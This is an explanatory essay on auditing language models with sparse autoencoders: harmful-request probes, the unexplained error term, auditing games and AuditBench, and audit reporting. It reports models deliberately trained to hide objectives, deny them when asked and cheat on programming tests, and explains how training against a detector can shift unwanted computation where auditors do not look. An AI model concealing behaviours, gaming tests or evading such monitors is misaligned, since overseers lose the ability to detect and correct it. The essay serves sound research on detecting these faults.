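The researchers trained the probes on activations from the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, using harmful and harmless requests. Some of these requests included jailbreaks, text intended to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers then tested the probes on collections of requests with jailbreaks that they had not used for training. The tests also included harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as listing synonyms for its key words.

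Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The ordinary probe reached 0.999 on the new kinds of requests. No single SAE feature separated harmful from harmless requests well, even among the training requests. Probes that used about 20 features separated the training requests well, but were distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new kinds.

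A probe that uses only a few features could fail because the information is spread over many others. Smith and colleagues therefore also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction. The next table shows how much worse it performed than a probe trained on the true activation.

| SAE | Training requests | Similar new requests | New kinds of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
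| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Smith and colleagues don't state the unit, but it is probably AUROC. If so, a loss of 0.048 means the share of pairs in the wrong order rises from about 0.1% to about 5%.

This experiment examines the error term indirectly, by measuring how much performance a detector loses without it. The loss was almost zero on familiar requests, so testing only those would have suggested that the reconstruction kept all the useful information. A probe trained on the error term alone would test its contents more directly.

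A probe on the true activation can use information in the error term without anyone interpreting it. If w contains the probe's weights, its score splits into two parts:

w · a = Σ xᵢ(w · dᵢ) + w · error

Suppose the probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds 1, and the features contribute 0.7 to the score while the error contributes 1.3. The total is 2.0, so the probe flags the request, but a detector that added up only the feature contributions would miss it. The probe needs labelled examples, however, so it is most useful when someone already knows what to look for.

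### Do poor probes show that SAEs are incomplete?

Smith and colleagues concluded from this and other work that their team should give basic SAE research lower priority. They still expect SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating unexplained behaviour.

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objects to treating the sparse-probe results as evidence that SAEs are incomplete. He thinks even a perfect dictionary might not help these probes, because the experiment mainly tests whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few concepts.

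His objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions. A perfect dictionary would leave no error, so the two probes would receive the same activation and perform equally well. The measured loss is therefore evidence that the dictionary is imperfect, which the results from a few features are not.

In the exchange that Marks reposted, a DeepMind researcher replied that detecting harmful intent is an important practical test, so the failure counts against SAEs whatever its cause. That is a reasonable argument for using the ordinary probe as a detector, but a weaker argument about completeness, since "harmful intent" may not correspond to any small group of features.

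In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels say that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. A dictionary with a smaller average error could still lose the information an auditor needs. An auditor interested in harmful requests should therefore measure detection of those requests directly.

### What have audits with SAE features found?

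In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask other people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes one such game. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers.

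The three teams succeeded by finding something, so they did not need to know what the SAE's error terms contained. Their success doesn't show whether anyone examined those terms, nor does it show that a team could have cleared a model by searching its features and finding nothing.

Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good alternative to the SAE in this game. He takes this as a sign that the training data was easier to understand without interpretability tools than the researchers had realised. The game is therefore weaker evidence for the value of SAEs than it first appeared.

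Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on many more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as scepticism about laws to regulate AI or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours when asked.

An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

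SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. They helped most with one model trained to be sceptical about AI regulation, where the success rate rose from 1 to 8 of 16 runs. The features pointed to regulation and criticism of governments, and the agent then asked about those topics. But the tool that generated text for the model to continue succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

In another case, a model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about code and puzzles and missed the behaviour. An auditor can therefore miss information that is in the explained part.

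The SAE tool listed the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 general prompts, then kept only the tokens whose features seemed to share a theme. The agent therefore received no information about the error terms, and this filter may have removed some tokens that the dictionary represented badly.

The dictionaries could also have missed what the special training added. Sheshadri and colleagues used public SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, which Goodfire had released before the 56 models existed. If training introduced a direction for a hidden behaviour and no existing feature represented that direction, it would fall into the error term. The success rates don't show how often this happened.

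*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE to audit reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It looked for the features that differed most between preferred and rejected answers. From a dictionary of 16,384 features, it kept 32 that another AI model rated as highly relevant to safety.

They used these 32 features to find the training examples that most strongly favoured safe answers. When they reversed the preferred answer in a small share of those examples, the new reward model became much worse at judging safety but hardly changed on ordinary conversation. This is good evidence that the features helped find influential examples.

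Shi and colleagues ranked examples by a score that includes only those 32 features, leaving out the other 16,352 and the SAE's error. The score therefore can't show whether a reward model also judges safety in other ways. An auditor could use the method to find suspicious examples, but not to claim that the remaining data is harmless.

### How much does finding nothing prove?

A search that finds nothing should lower our suspicion, by an amount that depends on how often the search would have found the problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. An audit would find it half of the time, and it never accuses a harmless model. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

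0.1 · 0.5 / (0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

If an audit would find a behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs, a run that finds nothing lowers the probability that the behaviour is present from 10% to only 9.4%. Readers therefore can't judge how much an empty result lowers that probability unless the audit report estimates the detection rate.

Repeating the audit may not help. If a tool always finds the same half of all possible hidden behaviours, its detection rate is 50%, but ten runs find no more than one run does. Similarly, a tool that reads only features would miss a behaviour that the model represents entirely in the error term, however many times the tool was run.

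We also can't put the rates reported by Sheshadri and colleagues directly into this formula. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. An agent that makes ten guesses will often get some wrong, and a real auditor would have to work out which guess to believe.

Sheshadri and colleagues also note that they added each behaviour through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. The detection rate for a naturally occurring problem could therefore be lower.

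### Finding unknown concepts and certifying known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people have often judged SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In their view, SAEs are most useful when nobody knows in advance which concept matters. Simpler methods often work better for detecting or changing a concept someone has already chosen.

For example, a researcher who wants to know which kinds of headlines attract readers might train an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, select the features that predict how many people click, and name each one. If one feature seems to represent surprise, the researcher can label headlines as surprising or not and test, without the SAE, whether surprise predicts clicks.

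That last step makes discovery less dependent on the dictionary's quality. If the feature has a misleading name, testing it on the labelled headlines will probably reveal the problem. If the dictionary lacks a useful feature, the researcher misses one idea but can still test the others. A claim that no harmful feature exists still depends heavily on the dictionary's quality, because the dictionary might be missing the harmful feature.

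In Smith and colleagues' probe experiment, for example, an SAE feature for question marks separated the first versions of their harmful and harmless prompts very well. They then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have learned to recognise punctuation. They confirmed the problem by looking at the prompts and corrected their data.

Peng and colleagues suggest that detectors built on SAEs perform worse partly because a reconstruction contains less information than the activation. In information terms, if â is the reconstruction of a, then for any concept Y:

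I(Y; â) ≤ I(Y; a)

This follows because the SAE computes â from a alone. The two sides of the formula can be equal for a particular concept, so it doesn't show that an SAE loses any information about harmful intent. The DeepMind comparison is useful because it measured the loss for that concept.

One reply to the argument for discovery is that SAEs may be good at it without being better than the alternatives. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results for detecting misleading patterns and poor-quality data.

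Peng and colleagues themselves mention the view that the most important problems involve known concepts. For example, a company that wants to block requests for malware already knows what it is looking for and can collect examples. Ordinary probes perform well on harmful intent, which supports this view in that case, but nobody can collect examples of a problem they haven't thought of.

Marks sees a third use, in cases where people know about an unwanted cue but have no data that separates it from the intended one. He puts more weight on these cases than on finding unexpected problems, to which he attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, for example, he and his colleagues removed the influence of gender from a biography classifier without using gender labels. He says concept bottleneck models are the only other method he knows of that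 could do this.

Switching off the gender features gives evidence that those features affected the classifier. It doesn't establish that the classifier no longer uses gender, because the error term might still carry that information. Testing this requires biographies in which gender and profession are uncorrelated. Marks also reports that deleting gendered words worked well here, so the task was easier than he had thought.

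Marks also distinguishes his hopes for SAEs from "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability. He thinks people who relied on that plan should now be much less optimistic. He doubts that a complete account would be much more valuable than an approximate one. This doubt is easier to defend when the goal is to find and fix faults than when it is to rule them out.

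### Can a large error serve as an alarm?

A large error might at least warn an auditor when not to trust an explanation. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CLIP, a network that matches images with written descriptions. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the name of each possible category.

They tried to improve CLIP's answers by strengthening the SAE features that were active on each photograph. If a is the activation, b the SAE's learned average and α the strength of the change, the new activation before rescaling is:

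a + α(a − b) − α · error

The middle term is the intended change, which emphasises what is distinctive about the photograph. The last term is an unwanted side effect of imperfect reconstruction. It is about √FVU times as long as the middle term, where FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained. At an FVU of 0.21, the last term is 46% as long as the middle term, and at 1.93 it is 39% longer.

Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore skipped the change and used CLIP's original answer whenever a photograph's FVU was too high. They trained one SAE on three collections of photographs. The strictest threshold was the 90th percentile of FVU among the training photographs in two of those collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

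| Photographs | CLIP alone | Always changed | With the alarm | Share changed with the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.63 | 64.27 | 99.9% |
| Birds | 51.76 | 48.81 | 51.76 | 0.0% |
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.80 | 0.1% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53 | 79.72 | 78.44 | 2.3% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61 | 30.76 | 30.39 | 54.2% |

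The alarm prevented losses of about 3 to 6 percentage points on the bird, aircraft and scene datasets, but it also prevented a gain of 1.2 points on Caltech101.

On EuroSAT, the size of the error was a misleading guide to which photographs the change would help. Changing only the photographs with a low error reduced accuracy by 1.22 points. Also changing the ones the alarm had excluded recovered 0.37 points, so the change helped slightly on those photographs.

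These comparisons assume that the runs differed only in the alarm, which can't be true of every result. On another collection, Tiny-ImageNet, the alarm at its loosest threshold excluded 0.66% of the photographs, yet accuracy was 1.09 points lower than without the alarm. Excluding that many photographs can't change accuracy by more than 0.66 points, so something else must have differed between those two runs.

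### Unfamiliar inputs can have a small error

A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that an input is normal. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reconstruct abnormal inputs far from their training data, so some anomalies go undetected. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) likewise warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal. Both discuss autoencoders in general, but the same problem can arise with a sparse autoencoder.

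An alternative is to look for unusual patterns of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compare the features active on a photograph with the average pattern for the category that the network predicted. They calculate the cosine similarity at several layers and flag the photograph if its average similarity across those layers is too low.

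On one of two image networks, the method had an average AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven existing methods. When set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, it also accepted 26.4% of unfamiliar ones, and 83.8% of those in the most difficult collection. On the other network, its AUROC was only slightly higher than the best existing method's.

This alarm uses the SAE's features and ignores the error term, so it can miss different problems than an alarm based on error size does. Suppose a dictionary has two features, which read the first and second numbers of an activation, and the typical activation is (4, 3, 0).

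| Activation | Feature strengths | Similarity to the typical pattern | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0) | 4 and 3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (0, 40, 0) | 0 and 40 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (4, 3, 9) | 4 and 3 | 1.0 | 9 |

Only the feature pattern reveals that the activation in the second row is unusual, and only the error reveals it in the third. Using both alarms would catch both cases, but neither alarm would go off for a harmful request written in ordinary language that activates familiar features in a familiar pattern.

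A large error also doesn't mean that an input is harmful. An alarm set to detect large errors would probably go off for the scrambled malware request, but it might also go off for a word puzzle. False alarms are more likely on long prompts. If the alarm goes off on 1% of ordinary tokens, independently for each token, about 63% of ordinary 100-token prompts would set it off (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The image experiment could safely leave CLIP's activation unchanged. A language model in normal use already runs unchanged, so switching off the explanation doesn't make its answer any safer. An operator would need another response, such as sending the prompt to a person or a separate detector.

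### An alarm for side channels

Comparing a concept model's answers with and without the side channel is a more direct alarm. A hospital could run every X-ray both ways and send it to a radiologist if the answers differ. Any answer the model gives without a radiologist would then be the same as the answer from the concepts alone.

This works for each X-ray separately, while the bound based on average agreement applies only to inputs like those in the test. In the audit described earlier, a radiologist would receive 10% of the hospital's X-rays. In a clinic that used only portable scanners, that share might rise to about 80%, but the alarm would still catch every answer that the side channel changed.

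The alarm doesn't detect wrong concept predictions or information leaked into the concept scores. Leakage poisoning shows that correcting the concepts may not be enough when the image is damaged, so the radiologist should decide the grade directly instead of only correcting the model's concepts.

The equivalent alarm for a language model would go off whenever the model's next token differed from the replacement model's. With current transcoders, the two differ so often that this alarm would probably be impractical.

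### Could training move computation into the remainder?

When an auditor finds a problem, the developer may try to correct it by training the model so that its explained part looks better. The unwanted computation may then move to a part that the auditor doesn't read.

A side channel can easily hide a model's reliance on a concept, because training adjusts the channel to improve the answer. Suppose an auditor objects that an X-ray model gives too much weight to the concept "over 70", and the developer sets that weight to zero and retrains the model. If age helps predict the recorded grades, the side channel can learn to estimate it from the image. The auditor would then see no weight on age, although age still affects the answer.

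A model can come to rely mainly on its side channel even when nobody tries to hide a concept. The standard bird model of Zabounidis and colleagues did so after ordinary training for accuracy, although its list of concepts was complete.

A developer might penalise a language-model feature that seems to represent deception. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, and this feature reads the first, but the dictionary has no feature for the second. A later layer that causes the unwanted behaviour reads both, with weights 0.6 and 0.8.

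| | Activation | Feature strength | Input to the later layer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | (0, 0) |
| After training | (0, 3.75) | 0 | 3.75 × 0.8 = 3 | (0, 3.75) |

The feature has disappeared, but the later layer receives the same input as before. Training could instead remove the behaviour itself, which is what the developer wants. The feature's strength would be zero in both cases, so the auditor has to test the behaviour separately.

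In this example, the auditor could notice the larger error by using the same dictionary before and after training. But if the dictionary had a poorly named feature for the second number, the computation would move to that feature and leave no error. A second dictionary that the developer had not used in training would be another check, although it might have the same gaps.

Sheshadri and colleagues found indirect evidence that training can make tools that use a model's internals less useful. They used documents describing certain behaviours to implant those behaviours in some models. After milder training against confessing, the tools raised an auditing agent's average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. After stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points compared with conversation alone.

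The results show that a tool can look useful on models with weak training against detection and stop helping when that training is stronger. They don't show that the hidden behaviour moved into the error terms. The training penalised what the models wrote, not their SAE features, and the agent may have made worse use of the tools.

### What should an audit report state about the remainder?

A reader needs enough detail to tell which claims the evidence supports. An audit report should therefore state:

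- What counts as the remainder, including whether it contains only error terms or also features that nobody examined or that pruning removed.
- How the auditor measured it, with the unit, the substitute value, the number of inputs and the agreement expected by chance.
- How the result varies between groups of inputs, and which individual inputs have the largest unexplained share.
- Whether the auditor searched the remainder, for example with probes, swaps or combined ablations, and what these tests found.
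- How often the same search finds known problems that researchers have planted, and how often it accuses harmless models.
- Whether developers used the audited concepts or features as training targets, and whether they changed the model after training the dictionary.

For the X-ray model, the auditor could report that the bone-spur score affects the grade and that removing the side channel changed 10% of the answers. The auditor should add that removing it changed 80% of the answers for portable scans, and that the cause is still unknown. These findings would not support a claim that the model ignores the scanner.
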